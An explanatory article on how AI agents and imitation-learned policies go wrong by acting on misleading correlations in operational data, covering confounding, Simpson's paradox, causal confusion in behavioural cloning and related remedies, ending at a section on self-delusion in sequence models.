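# AI agents that act on misleading correlations in operational data

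## What is the difference between predicting from logs and acting on them?

Operational data, or logs, record what a system, its operators and its users did, and what happened next. For example, cloud providers log outages, hospitals log admissions, and shops log orders. These records aren't collected for experiments. The people and programs that took the recorded actions had reasons for them, and those reasons often affected the outcomes too. Logs are therefore good for predicting what will happen if everyone keeps acting as before, but much less reliable for predicting what will happen if someone acts differently.

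Broadly, an agent is any system that picks actions based on what it observes. Researchers call its rule for picking them a policy, which usually comes from training on past data. Narrower definitions vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 products and includes only systems that work with little supervision, pursue goals over several steps, handle loosely specified tasks and change their surroundings through tools, which in practice requires write access to a computer. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

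Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, for example, helps keep cloud services running. It correlates monitoring data to find the likely cause of a failure, and it can restart an unhealthy service, either after a person approves or automatically if engineers have authorized the action in advance. When Microsoft opened the product to all customers in 2026, it was running more than 1,300 of these agents on its own services and reported that they had mitigated over 35,000 incidents. Before each restart, a person or the agent has to judge whether restarting will help, and the obvious evidence to use is the record of past incidents.

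### Seeing a value and setting it

Let T be 1 if a service was restarted and 0 if it wasn't, and let Y be 1 if it recovered and 0 if it didn't. The probability of recovery given that a restart took place, P(Y = 1 | T = 1), can be computed from the log as the share of restarts that were followed by recovery. An agent deciding whether to restart a service needs the probability of recovery if it makes the restart happen, whatever the operators would have done. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as P(Y = 1 | do(T = 1)). Setting a variable by acting on it is called an intervention, and the "do" distinguishes it from observing the value the variable happened to take.

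Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, explain the difference with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from each variable to the ones it directly affects. In their example, hot weather raises both ice-cream sales and violent crime, so the graph has arrows from temperature to sales and to crime, but none between sales and crime. Somebody who sees high sales can rightly expect more crime. But shutting every ice-cream shop would not change the crime rate, because an intervention removes only the arrows leading into the variable it sets. Here it removes the arrow from temperature to sales and leaves the one from temperature to crime. The method assumes that the action has no side effects. If a restart also empties a cache that other services use, the graph needs an arrow for that effect.

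The probability of an outcome when a condition is observed sometimes equals its probability when the condition is imposed, depending on how the data were generated. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, illustrates this with a hypothetical population in which half the people exercise. Exercise prevents both overweight and heart disease, and each independently affects a third of the people who do not exercise. Heart disease then has a probability of 1/6 overall and 1/3 among the overweight, but making everyone overweight would leave the overall probability at 1/6. If the first effect is reversed, so that being overweight leads people to exercise, and exercise still prevents heart disease, the probability of heart disease is 1/6 both among people observed to be overweight and when everyone is made overweight.

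The restarts in a log are rarely interventions in the causal sense that an agent needs. According to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), an action counts as do(X = x) when the agent's own control signal sets X, independently of whatever normally determines X. Operators' restarts fail this condition because operators look at an incident before deciding whether to restart. The usual safeguards on an agent's tools do not catch this problem. Rovai (2026) points out in *CIVeX* that a command can have the right format, comply with policy and lead to a plausible next state, yet still harm the outcome.

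### How a log comes to mislead

A spurious correlation is a statistical association that does not reflect the causal effect an agent would rely on when it acts. The most common source is a confounder, something that causes both an action (or a cue) and an outcome. For example, heavy traffic slows pages down and also makes a control program add servers. In the log, pages are therefore slower when there are more servers, and an agent that acted on this correlation would remove servers.

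An agent may also mistake an effect for a cause. Operators close alerts after a service recovers, so closed alerts correlate with healthy services, but closing an alert doesn't repair the service. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of the pressure gauge on an espresso machine. The reading is an excellent guide to the boiler pressure, but forcing the needle to zero doesn't change that pressure. A driving policy makes the same mistake if it brakes because the dashboard brake light is on, since the light is a result of braking.

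Misleading correlations created by selection are harder to spot because they may not exist outside the selected data. A collider is a variable that two others both affect, and selecting data by its value makes those two correlate. Suppose a help desk opens a ticket whenever a machine has a full disk or a faulty network link, and each fault independently affects one machine in ten. Among machines with tickets, all those with a working link have a full disk, compared with one in ten of those with a faulty link. An agent trained only on tickets could learn to associate network faults with free disk space. Epidemiologists call this Berkson's paradox, in which unrelated diseases appear negatively correlated when a study includes only hospital patients.

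### A restart that looks helpful

Confounding can do worse than exaggerate an effect. Take a log of 1,000 incidents, half of them mild and half severe:

| | Restarted | Recovered | Not restarted | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (500) | 400 | 320 (80%) | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| Severe (500) | 100 | 30 (30%) | 400 | 160 (40%) |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 350 (70%) | 500 | 250 (50%) |

Over the whole log, 70% of services recovered after a restart and 50% recovered without one. But among both mild and severe incidents, the recovery rate was 10 percentage points lower with a restart than without one. The overall rate is higher for restarts because operators mostly restarted services with mild incidents, which tend to recover anyway. Mild incidents made up four in five of the restarted cases and one in five of the others. Severity is therefore a confounder, with arrows in the causal graph to both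 restart and recovery.

To find what a restart does, one has to undo the operators' choice of cases. Two things stay the same when an agent takes over the decision. The mix of mild and severe incidents does not change, since restarting a service has no influence on how bad the incident was to begin with. Nor does the chance of recovery for an incident of given severity that gets a given treatment. What disappears is the link from severity to restart. Writing Z for severity, this yields the backdoor adjustment formula:

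P(Y = y | do(T = t)) = Σ_z P(Y = y | T = t, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

The expected recovery rate if every incident got the same treatment is the average of that treatment's recovery rates in each severity group, weighted by the group's share of all incidents. For restarts, that is 0.80 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.55. For leaving services alone, it is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.65. The raw figures use the same four recovery rates but weight them by each group's share of the incidents that got that treatment, which gives 0.80 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.70 for restarts and 0.90 × 0.2 + 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.50 for leaving services alone. An agent that restarts every service because of the 20-point advantage in the log will get 55% recovery, when doing nothing would have given 65%.

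Pearl, Glymour and Jewell work through a drug trial of 700 patients in which the pooled figures make the drug look harmful, but adjusting for sex gives recovery rates of 83.2% with the drug and 78.2% without it. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

The finer table is sometimes the wrong one to use, as the same numbers can show. Suppose nobody graded the incidents beforehand, and "mild" and "severe" describe how they looked an hour after the decision. If operators had assigned restarts at random, the higher share of mild cases among the restarts would be part of the effect of restarting. Averaging within the groups would leave out that benefit, and the raw comparison, 70% against 50%, would be correct. The table is the same in both scenarios. Pearl (2013) notes in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* that teachers now use the paradox to show the limits of statistical methods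 and the need for causal considerations.

The backdoor criterion determines which variables can go into the formula. A set Z qualifies if no member of it is a consequence of T and if it blocks every path between T and Y that begins with an arrow into T. Severity can be included if it was judged before the restart, but measurements taken afterwards can't. Adding a collider to the set can open a closed path, so controlling for every column in the database is unsafe. The formula also requires that both decisions had some chance of happening within each group, which Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) call overlap in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. If operators had restarted every mild incident, the log would contain no mild incidents without a restart from which to calculate the 90%.

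Now suppose nobody recorded severity, so only the bottom row of the table is left. That row fits the story above, in which restarts lower recovery by 10 points. It fits equally well with a story in which operators tossed a coin and restarts raise recovery by 20 points. Ten million more incidents from the same operators would make the 70% and 50% estimates more precise but would not help to choose between the stories. In the terms of Kaddour and colleagues, the effect is not identifiable, and this limit applies to any learner, however capable. A policy trained on this log alone would be the same in both cases, even though restarts improve recovery in only one of them. By the standard of Kenton and colleagues, it would hardly count as an agent's policy.

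An analyst can sometimes estimate an action's effect even when a confounder is missing from the logs. If operators never saw the severity itself and went only by a priority label on the ticket, then every path from severity to the restart runs through the label, and adjusting for the label is enough. But the analyst has to know how the operators decided, and a table of outcomes does not contain that information. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, the harder problem in practice is often that nobody thought of the confounder.

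### When a forecast is enough

Plenty of decisions need no causal estimate from the log. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, contrast a person who sees clouds and wonders about an umbrella with an official who faces a drought and considers paying for a rain dance. Both want to know about rain. If π is the payoff, X₀ the decision and Y the outcome, the value of changing the decision splits into two parts:

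dπ/dX₀ = (∂π/∂X₀)(Y) + (∂π/∂Y) · (∂Y/∂X₀)

Evaluating the term before the plus sign requires a forecast of Y. The term after it contains ∂Y/∂X₀, the effect of the decision on the outcome. Umbrellas do not affect the weather, so that effect is zero and a forecast is enough, whatever correlations it rests on. A rain dance is useful only if it brings rain, so the decision to perform one depends entirely on the effect. An agent that brings in extra support staff before a predicted peak in calls has an umbrella problem. It still needs information about how extra staff would help, but that information does not have to come from the correlation that predicts the peak.

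Kleinberg and colleagues studied hip and knee replacements among older Americans on Medicare, the public health insurance program. The benefits of surgery build up over a patient's remaining years, so operating on someone who dies within months is painful and futile. The researchers used earlier insurance claims to predict who would die between one and twelve months after surgery. Of the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk, 24% died in that period. The researchers estimated that giving those operations to eligible patients at median risk instead would avert about 10,500 futile procedures and redirect 158 million dollars a year. They excluded deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused them, and a pure forecast should not include effects of the decision.

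Problems arise when an institution uses a forecast to decide who should get an intervention meant to change the forecast outcome. Liu and colleagues compare selecting cases by baseline risk, E[Y(0) | X], which is the outcome expected without the action for a case with features X, and selecting them by E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], the difference the action is expected to make. They grant that helping the neediest can be a legitimate aim in itself, and ask that institutions choose it openly. But high risk is not evidence of high benefit. In the restart example, severe incidents have the lowest recovery rate without a restart, at 40%. An agent that restarted the highest-risk cases would lower that rate to 30%, even if its risk model were accurate for every group.

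### A wrong effect and a correlation that breaks

In the restart example, the agent is wrong about the effect from the start. Restarts lowered recovery throughout the period of the log, so 70% was already the wrong number to act on. Other correlations are sound until somebody acts on them. For example, the same log supports a forecast that 82% of mild incidents and 38% of severe ones end in recovery, and this will hold while operators keep to their habits. The rates fall to 80% and 30% if an agent restarts everything, and rise to 90% and 40% if it restarts nothing. The forecast fails in both cases because it depended on the operators' behaviour, which the agent has replaced.

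Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions performative when they influence the outcome they aim to predict. Predictions can also influence outcomes by changing how other people behave. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of borrowers who rearrange their finances to suit a credit-scoring model until the score no longer works. Engineers see these effects as distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those in which the model is used, and they usually respond by retraining on newer data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that under certain conditions repeated retraining settles on a model whose predictions fit the outcomes that follow from acting on them.

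Retraining is a poor way to correct a wrong effect estimate, though. After the agent has restarted every service for a month, the new log will show a 55% recovery rate, which is the correct value of P(Y = 1 | do(T = 1)). But the log will contain no services left alone, so it will lack the 65% recovery rate without restarts that would expose the mistake. An engineer comparing the new log with the old one would see recovery after restarts drop from 70% to 55% and might well look for a fault in the service.

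Monitoring the model's accuracy does not reliably catch either failure. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that has been giving palliative radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients and decides to reserve it for those with the best predicted survival. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to radiation. These patients now die sooner, the gap between the groups widens, and the model separates short from long survivors better than it did before the change. The paper also analyses calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. In the setting it analyses, where doctors previously treated everyone or no one, a model that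 is well calibrated both before and after deployment has left the distribution of outcomes unchanged, so it was of no use for deciding whom to treat.

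## Why can an agent copy an expert accurately and still act badly?

An engineer can avoid estimating the effects of actions by training an agent to copy people who already do the job well. In behavioural cloning, a policy learns by supervised learning to predict an expert's actions from what the expert observed. A policy cloned from the operators in the restart example would learn which incidents they respond to with a restart, and nobody would have to work out what a restart does. It would inherit the operators' mistakes, but if it predicted their decisions well, one would expect it to do about as well as they did.

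Cloned policies sometimes do far worse than that. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates one reason with two neural networks of the same design that learn to drive from a person's demonstrations. The first receives the whole camera image, including the windshield and dashboard, and the second receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both fit the demonstrations well, but only the second drives well on the road. The first network learned to brake when the dashboard brake light is on, which is the mistake mentioned earlier.

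Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, the driver brakes five times for 20 frames each, and a light visible in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only on the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, so it agrees with the driver on 990 frames. On the road, the rule is useless. The light is off when the car sets out, so the car never brakes and the light never comes on. A network that responded to pedestrians but misjudged 3% of the frames would score lower on the recording but drive much more safely.

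Testing on recordings left out of training, which is how engineers usually guard against bad rules, doesn't help here because the same driver made those recordings. The light follows the brake in them too, so the rule scores 99% again. The correlation breaks only when the policy controls the pedal.

de Haan and colleagues draw this as a causal graph. Let X^t be the observation at time t and A^t the expert's action. The previous observation and action, Z^t = [X^(t−1), A^(t−1)], influence every part of X^t. If the driver braked a moment ago for a pedestrian, the light is now on. The pedestrian is probably still there too, and is a reason to keep braking. Z is thus a confounder that makes the light correlate with the next action, although the graph has no arrow from the light to that action. The paper calls the resulting failure causal misidentification, and most later work calls it causal confusion: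 the policy relies on correlates of the right action in place of its causes.

The policy should reproduce P(A | do(X)), the action the expert would take if somebody set the observation by hand. Switching the brake light on and off while watching the driver would quickly show that the light does not cause the driver to brake, since the driver would not react. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a model can correctly predict the expert's action under all such interventions only if it has the right causal graph.

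### Tests with the previous action in view

De Haan and colleagues tested whether trained policies fail this way by adding the previous action to the input in five standard tasks. The tasks were MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the games, they printed a symbol for the previous action in a corner of the screen. For comparison, they trained networks with the same architecture on the same demonstrations, but left the game images unchanged and, in MountainCar and Hopper, replaced the previous action with random noise. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning.

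All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. The scores of policies that didn't receive the previous action as input approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, while policies that did receive it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy that received the previous action predicted the expert's moves more accurately than the one that didn't, but played worse.

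The symbol on the screen is artificial, but any record of the recent past contains similar information. de Haan and colleagues therefore also reproduce driving results that Wang and colleagues published in 2019. Those policies drove in the video game Grand Theft Auto V from overhead images, and one version also received the car's own recent path:

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
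| Perplexity on held-out demonstrations (lower means better prediction) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with history predicted the expert's actions better but drove little more than half as far as the policy without it. The difference in collisions is less certain because the counts varied widely (±5.72 with history and ±2.55 without). These figures also don't show what in the history misled the policy. De Haan and colleagues infer causal confusion from the fact that more information led to better predictions but worse driving.

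### Searching for the right causal graph

A common test for finding the true causes of an expert's actions in demonstrations can fail. It checks whether a variable still carries information about the action once the confounder is known. de Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar with the previous action added. On their own, the two true causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action, and the misleading variable shared 0.654. Once the previous state and action were known, all three values fell below 0.03, and the misleading variable had the highest. The test fails because the task's physics is deterministic. The previous state and action already fix the current state, so the true causes provide no further information about the expert's action.

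Their remedy is to experiment, and it starts by describing each observation with n separate variables. Each variable either is or isn't a cause of the expert's action, which makes 2^n possible graphs. A graph G can be written as a string of n ones and zeros. Training a separate policy for every graph would be hopeless, as 30 variables already give more than a billion, so they train a single network:

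π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

The product X ⊙ G sets every variable that G excludes to zero. The network also receives G, which identifies the excluded inputs. Training repeatedly draws a new G at random, so the finished network can act as the policy for any graph, including those that exclude the brake light.

The paper describes two ways to choose among these policies. If an expert is available, the researchers run a mixture of the policies and ask the expert what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most. Graphs whose policies match the expert's answers score well. If no expert is available, the researchers sample a graph, run its policy for one episode and record the total reward.

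In both cases, a linear regression turns the scores into a weight for each variable, and a graph is more probable when its variables have a higher total weight. One trial therefore changes the probability of every graph that shares a variable with the one tested. For example, a policy that waits for the brake light earns little reward, which lowers the light's weight and makes every graph that includes it less probable. After enough trials, the method returns the most probable graph.

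Trial runs closed most of the gap on MountainCar and Hopper within tens of episodes, and the chosen graphs contained the true causes and left out the previous action. In the games, a second network first had to compress each image into 30 or 50 variables. Trial runs then removed all of the damage from the added symbol in Pong and UpNDown, and much of it in Enduro. Expert queries worked less well, helping on MountainCar and Hopper but not in the games. The paper suggests this is probably because agreement with an expert is an imperfect stand-in for reward.

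The obvious alternative to the graph search is DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the most widely used method for learning from an expert who remains available. It runs the learner's current policy, asks the expert what to do in the situations that came up, adds the answers to the training data and retrains. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) presents it as the extension of cloning for a learner that drifts into situations the expert rarely or never visited. DAgger also overcame the problem caused by the added action in de Haan and colleagues' tests, but it needed hundreds of expert queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper, far more than the graph search.

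The graph search requires someone to try out bad policies, which is easy in a game but unacceptable on a road. It also requires cleanly separated variables. When the researchers scrambled the three MountainCar variables by a fixed rotation, so that each input mixed causes with the previous action, the final score dropped from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. They tested the remedy only on tasks to which they had added the misleading cue themselves.

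### What other remedies need to know

Later methods try to do without the trial runs, but they have to make assumptions about the misleading cue instead. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) assume that the cue is the previous action. They describe a car that waits at a red light and drives off when the light turns green. A policy that repeats the driver's last action is right at every moment except when the driver switches from brake to throttle. A network that receives two consecutive frames can work out the last action from them and score almost perfectly by repeating it, but in use it would wait at the light forever. Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem and expect it wherever an expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the past ones are easy to recover from the input.

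In tests on six simulated robots, a small network predicted each action from the previous nine. Its predictions were more accurate for the cloned policy than for the expert on all six robots, and for Hopper the error was about eight times smaller. Policies with more predictable actions tended to earn less reward. Some cloned policies for HalfCheetah, a running robot, never started moving.

Withholding the earlier frame is a poor solution because a single frame contains no velocities. In five of the six tasks, the policies did even worse without it. Wen and colleagues instead train an encoder, which turns the frames into a set of features e_t, against an adversary that tries to recover the previous action a_(t−1) from those features. The previous and next actions are so alike that removing all trace of the previous one would also remove much of what the encoder needs to predict the next. The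 adversary therefore also receives the next action a_t. The encoder maximizes the conditional entropy H(a_(t−1) | e_t, a_t), so it gains only by discarding information about the previous action that the next action does not already contain. A further penalty limits how much information the features hold overall.

The method raised the average reward on Hopper from 293 to 1,086, against 1,780 for the expert, and on the walking robot Walker2d from 592 to 1,296, against 2,428. DAgger with 1,000 expert queries did slightly better on Hopper (1,120) and much better on Walker2d (2,170). On Hopper, a variant without the information penalty had about ten times the error of plain cloning in predicting the expert's next action, yet it earned more than twice the reward. Choosing between the two by held-out error would therefore have meant picking the worse-performing one. Wen and colleagues found no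 significant improvement when the input was camera images.

A designer who does not know which cue will mislead a policy can train the policy not to depend on any single cue. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) reports that policies cloned on ordinary Pong images relied on the score display and struggled when researchers masked it. Policies trained on masked images played well with or without the display. The paper's method, OREO, sorts the parts of an image into groups that roughly correspond to objects and randomly hides whole groups during training. Across 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen, OREO raised the mean score from 73.2% to 105.6% of the human level. In a driving simulator, it raised the success rate from 43% to 70% on routes with one turn, and from 18% to 30% on full navigation with other traffic.

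OREO needs neither an expert nor trial runs, but it does not identify the causes. It reduces the policy's dependence on a misleading object without eliminating it, and it works only on images. *GABRIL* (2025) instead records where human demonstrators look and steers the policy towards those parts of the image. This works to the extent that people look at what they act on.

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that people who collect demonstrations can usually choose how each one begins. No action precedes the first moment, so if the researcher also sets the starting state at random, nothing earlier can make that state correlate with the brake light or any other part of the observation. The method then checks each part of the observation. It keeps a part if some variable of the starting state correlates both with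 that part and with an action the expert takes soon afterwards, and masks it otherwise. It masks the brake light because the starting state has no influence on it.

Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with enough demonstrations, this procedure never masks a real cause. The proof assumes that the expert's rule does not change over time, that the expert reacts only to information about the underlying state, within a known number of steps, and that the probabilities are smooth. In two simulated tasks, balancing a pole and reaching for a target, the masked policy clearly beat plain cloning. It came close to a policy from which a person had removed the misleading cue by hand in the pole task, but fell short of one in the reaching task, probably because the image variables were not cleanly separated.

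In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) returned to passive data to address collisions and the inertia problem, in which a car stops in traffic and then fails to move off. Their system compresses the scene into 128 variables and keeps those whose past values improve predictions of the car's speed, a criterion known as Granger causality. Only two variables met this criterion. In simulation, the method cut inertia failures by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30% compared with earlier systems. But Granger causality identifies true causes only if the data include everything that influences the speed. If something relevant is missing, a brake light could meet the criterion without being a cause.

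### Causal confusion or covariate shift?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that most of these failures come from covariate shift, a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the right response to each input the same, rather than from a causal problem. They object to the causal account because the supposed confounder, the previous state and action, is fully recorded.

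In the invented recording above, the driver brakes in every frame with a pedestrian ahead, whether or not the light is on. Given unlimited data covering every combination of pedestrian and light, a flexible enough network would learn this by plain cloning and ignore the light. Cloning fails in practice because the combinations that reveal this are so rare. A pedestrian is ahead with the light off only on the first frame of each stop, which is five of the 1,000 frames. On this account, limited data or a limited model causes the failure, and feedback makes it worse because each mistake changes the next input in a way that makes another mistake more likely.

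Spencer and colleagues use earlier results by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell to show how much feedback can multiply mistakes. If a policy makes T decisions in a row and has an error rate of ε in situations like those the expert demonstrated, it would make about Tε mistakes by staying in such situations. But a single mistake can lead it into unfamiliar situations, where it may get all the remaining decisions wrong. The worst-case total for cloning is therefore T²ε. For 100 decisions and an error rate of 1%, that is 100, so every decision could be wrong. DAgger trains on the situations that the policy itself brings about, which reduces the bound to uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total in the long run. If mistakes are easy to recover from and u is 1, the bound in the same example is one mistake.

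How badly the learner performs depends on its model and on which situations the expert has visited. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes. In the easy regime, the model can represent the expert's policy exactly, and more demonstrations are enough. In the hard regime, it can't, and the expert never visits some of the situations the learner will reach, so someone has to keep asking the expert what to do. In the middle regime, the model is imperfect, but the expert has visited every situation at least occasionally. For this case, they propose running the learner in a simulator to find which situations it reaches, then giving more weight to the expert's examples from those situations. The error then grows in proportion to T again, without new queries to the expert.

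They also reran standard benchmarks. With 25 demonstrations, plain cloning scored −107.8 on MountainCar, where the expert scored −99.6, and 3,258 on Hopper, where the expert scored 3,554. They report that cloning also gave reasonable results when they repeated de Haan and colleagues' experiments with stronger optimization and different models. Because cloning left almost no room for improvement, the benchmarks were too easy to test their own method.

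One of de Haan and colleagues' own results supports this view. They tested generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which lets the learner act during training and adjusts its policy until its behaviour is hard to tell from the expert's. On Hopper, GAIL learned about equally well with and without the previous action in its input, though it needed roughly 1,500 episodes. A learner trained on the consequences of its own actions does not seem to need a separate search for causes. So when the inputs include everything the expert reacted to, covariate shift explains why cloning goes wrong, and "causal confusion" describes which inputs the policy relies on. The causal description can still save effort, and Spencer and colleagues grant that the graph search may need far fewer queries than DAgger.

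Covariate shift does not fully explain the failures when the inputs are incomplete. Spencer and colleagues concede that if a confounder were missing from the data, cloning would fail even with unlimited demonstrations, and that de Haan and colleagues would then be right. Information is often missing in practice. Wen and colleagues gave their robots only joint positions, and plain cloning scored 293 on Hopper, about a sixth of the expert's score.

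Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, show how the error arises. Consider an airline whose experts set ticket prices. They know about seasons and events that the log omits. The recorded prices also include fluctuating operating costs, which the experts did not know when they decided. If s_t is the recorded state, u_t what only the experts know and w_t the noise that nobody sees, the recorded action is

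a_t = π_E(s_t, u_t) + w_t

Here π_E is the experts' policy. A policy cloned from the whole recorded history h_t learns the average recorded action for that history:

E[a_t | h_t] = E[π_E(s_t, u_t) | h_t] + E[w_t | h_t]

The first term on the right is the best available imitation of the experts. The second would be zero if the noise were unrelated to the history, but past prices partly reflect past costs, and costs persist. The cloned agent therefore learns the cost fluctuations as if the experts had intended them. As in the restart example, more data of the same kind would not correct the error.

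Shao and colleagues get around this by assuming that the noise fades, so that its value now is independent of its value k steps ago. The history up to that earlier point, h_(t−k), then says nothing about the current noise, while it still helps to predict the current state. Statisticians call a variable with these properties an instrument. The policy π to look for is the one whose errors average out to zero given the older history:

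E[a_t − π(h_t) | h_(t−k)] = 0

The algorithm first learns to generate plausible continuations of the older history, then trains the policy on these instead of the real continuations, which contain the noise. In a simulated ticket market, the algorithm came closest to the experts, while ordinary cloning did little better than random pricing, with or without the history. The algorithm's advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer. With noise that persisted for 20 steps, it was barely better than a method that ignores what the experts know.

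The method also requires that the noise is simply added to the action, and that someone knows k or an upper limit for it, which the data generally can't confirm. Shao and colleagues advise against relying on these assumptions in healthcare, where the effects of hidden factors are typically not additive. DAgger can also handle hidden confounders if an expert is available to answer its queries.

Sometimes knowing the causal structure is enough to remove a compromised input. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) tests this with a simulated four-legged robot in a windy maze, where the wind disturbs the compass. Policies that use the compass treat the wind's effect on it as the robot's heading, and they steer the robot into walls when the wind changes. Causal methods leave the compass out and steer by position, joint angles and velocities.

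### Robot and driving policies since 2025

Since the tests of 2019 to 2021, many robot policies have become diffusion policies, which start from random actions and refine them step by step. They usually predict a sequence of future actions, called an action chunk, at once. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) checked whether these policies still copy their past actions. Like Wen and colleagues, they measured how predictable each action was from the one before it. Older policies trained by regression were more predictable than the expert, which is consistent with the copycat account. Diffusion policies had the opposite fault, as their actions depended on the previous action about 10 to 100 times less strongly than the expert's did.

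These policies still did worse when they received past observations, so history can mislead a policy even if it does not copy its past actions. Wen and colleagues remove information about past actions, but Torne and colleagues preserve it by training the policy to predict its past actions along with its future ones. They report that this tripled the average success of policies with long histories and raised success to 80% on some tasks that existing methods failed entirely.

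Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, found that this remedy helped only under certain conditions, and looked for a deeper cause. They used tasks that require memory, such as entering a seven-digit password on buttons that change places every round. Policies that received the history did not collapse as in older reports, partly because they predicted long chunks of actions. The researchers also measured the error in reading the number of buttons already pressed from a policy's internal features. From expert recordings to the policy's own runs, this error grew 7.2-fold for policies that predicted 10 steps ahead and 2.9-fold for those that predicted 50. Even with long chunks, the policies performed well below one that received the true count.

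An experiment by Sobol Mark and colleagues bears on the dispute over covariate shift. They trained the part of the network that processes images to report the number of buttons pressed, which the policy needs to know. If policies failed only because they picked the wrong features, this training should have fixed them. Accuracy improved on unseen expert recordings, but on the policy's own runs it fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. The network had learned to infer the count from cues that were reliable only while the expert was pressing the buttons.

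Sobol Mark and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is coverage, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length and near-perfect demonstrations contain very few of them. This is close to what Spencer and colleagues argued about rare situations, and it is evidence against the idea that a better training objective alone will fix cloning. Their solution, Big Picture Policies, uses a vision-language model to pick out the few past frames in which something important happened, such as a button press. The policy receives only those frames and the current view. This shrinks the space of histories, so a robot that misses the sugar bowl twice before filling the spoon has nearly the same input as one that succeeds at once. On four tasks with real robots, the success rate was 70% higher than the best alternative's. Someone must still specify which events matter for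 each task.

Misleading cues in robot learning can come from the current scene as well as from the past. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) describes a two-armed robot that learned to pick up a cube with one arm and pass it to the other. Its performance dropped sharply after a mild change to the scene because its decisions depended on the surroundings as well as the cube.

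In driving research, the problem often appears as a gap between results on two kinds of test. An open-loop test compares a system's planned path with what a recorded driver did, and a closed-loop test lets the system drive. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) attributes the gap to causal confusion in systems that do well on the first test and much worse on the second. The system it proposes outperformed earlier ones on the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive, with a mean success rate of 48.64%. The remaining failures could have many causes, and the success rate doesn't show how many were due to misleading cues.

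Other papers point to specific inputs. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) reports that many planners have such easy access to the car's own motion that they can plan from it and bypass much of the scene. Its proposed design adds a branch that plans from the surroundings alone. *End-to-end Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera* (2025) reports that a network given several successive frames relied on how the background shifted as the car moved, instead of on the vehicle it was meant to follow. This made the network unusable in closed-loop driving. The remedy is a mask based on what each part of the scene is. The same paper credits LeCun and colleagues with first reporting the effect in their 2005 work on off-road driving, where they responded by using a single frame.

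The clearest recent case is a driving controller in *Beyond Planning* (2026). Its designers found that measured acceleration almost reveals the previous command, so a network that received it could copy that command instead of working out a new one. Each upshift briefly interrupted the engine's torque and reduced acceleration, and the controller then responded to the low acceleration with commands that kept it low. The designers removed acceleration from the input and kept only the forward speed and the rate of turning. They also had to compute the rate of turning from past measurements alone, because the usual formula also uses the next frame and would have leaked the expert's next state into the training data.

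## When does an agent mistake its own actions for evidence?

Experts often know things that the log omits, like the airline staff who knew about upcoming events, and their actions reveal some of what they know. If experienced operators check the database first, the fault is probably there, and a model that predicts what operators do next should learn to infer this. The inference fails when the model takes over the operators' job. The model checks the database because operators often do, and its check is added to the history it uses to predict the next step. Since the check looks just like an expert's, the model can mistake it for evidence that the fault is in the database.

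*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses this mistake in sequence models, which predict each item in a sequence from the items before it, as a language model predicts the next word. Such a model can act by sampling its next action from its prediction of what an expert would do. The paper uses the term "self-delusion" for what happens when the model then treats that action as evidence about the world.

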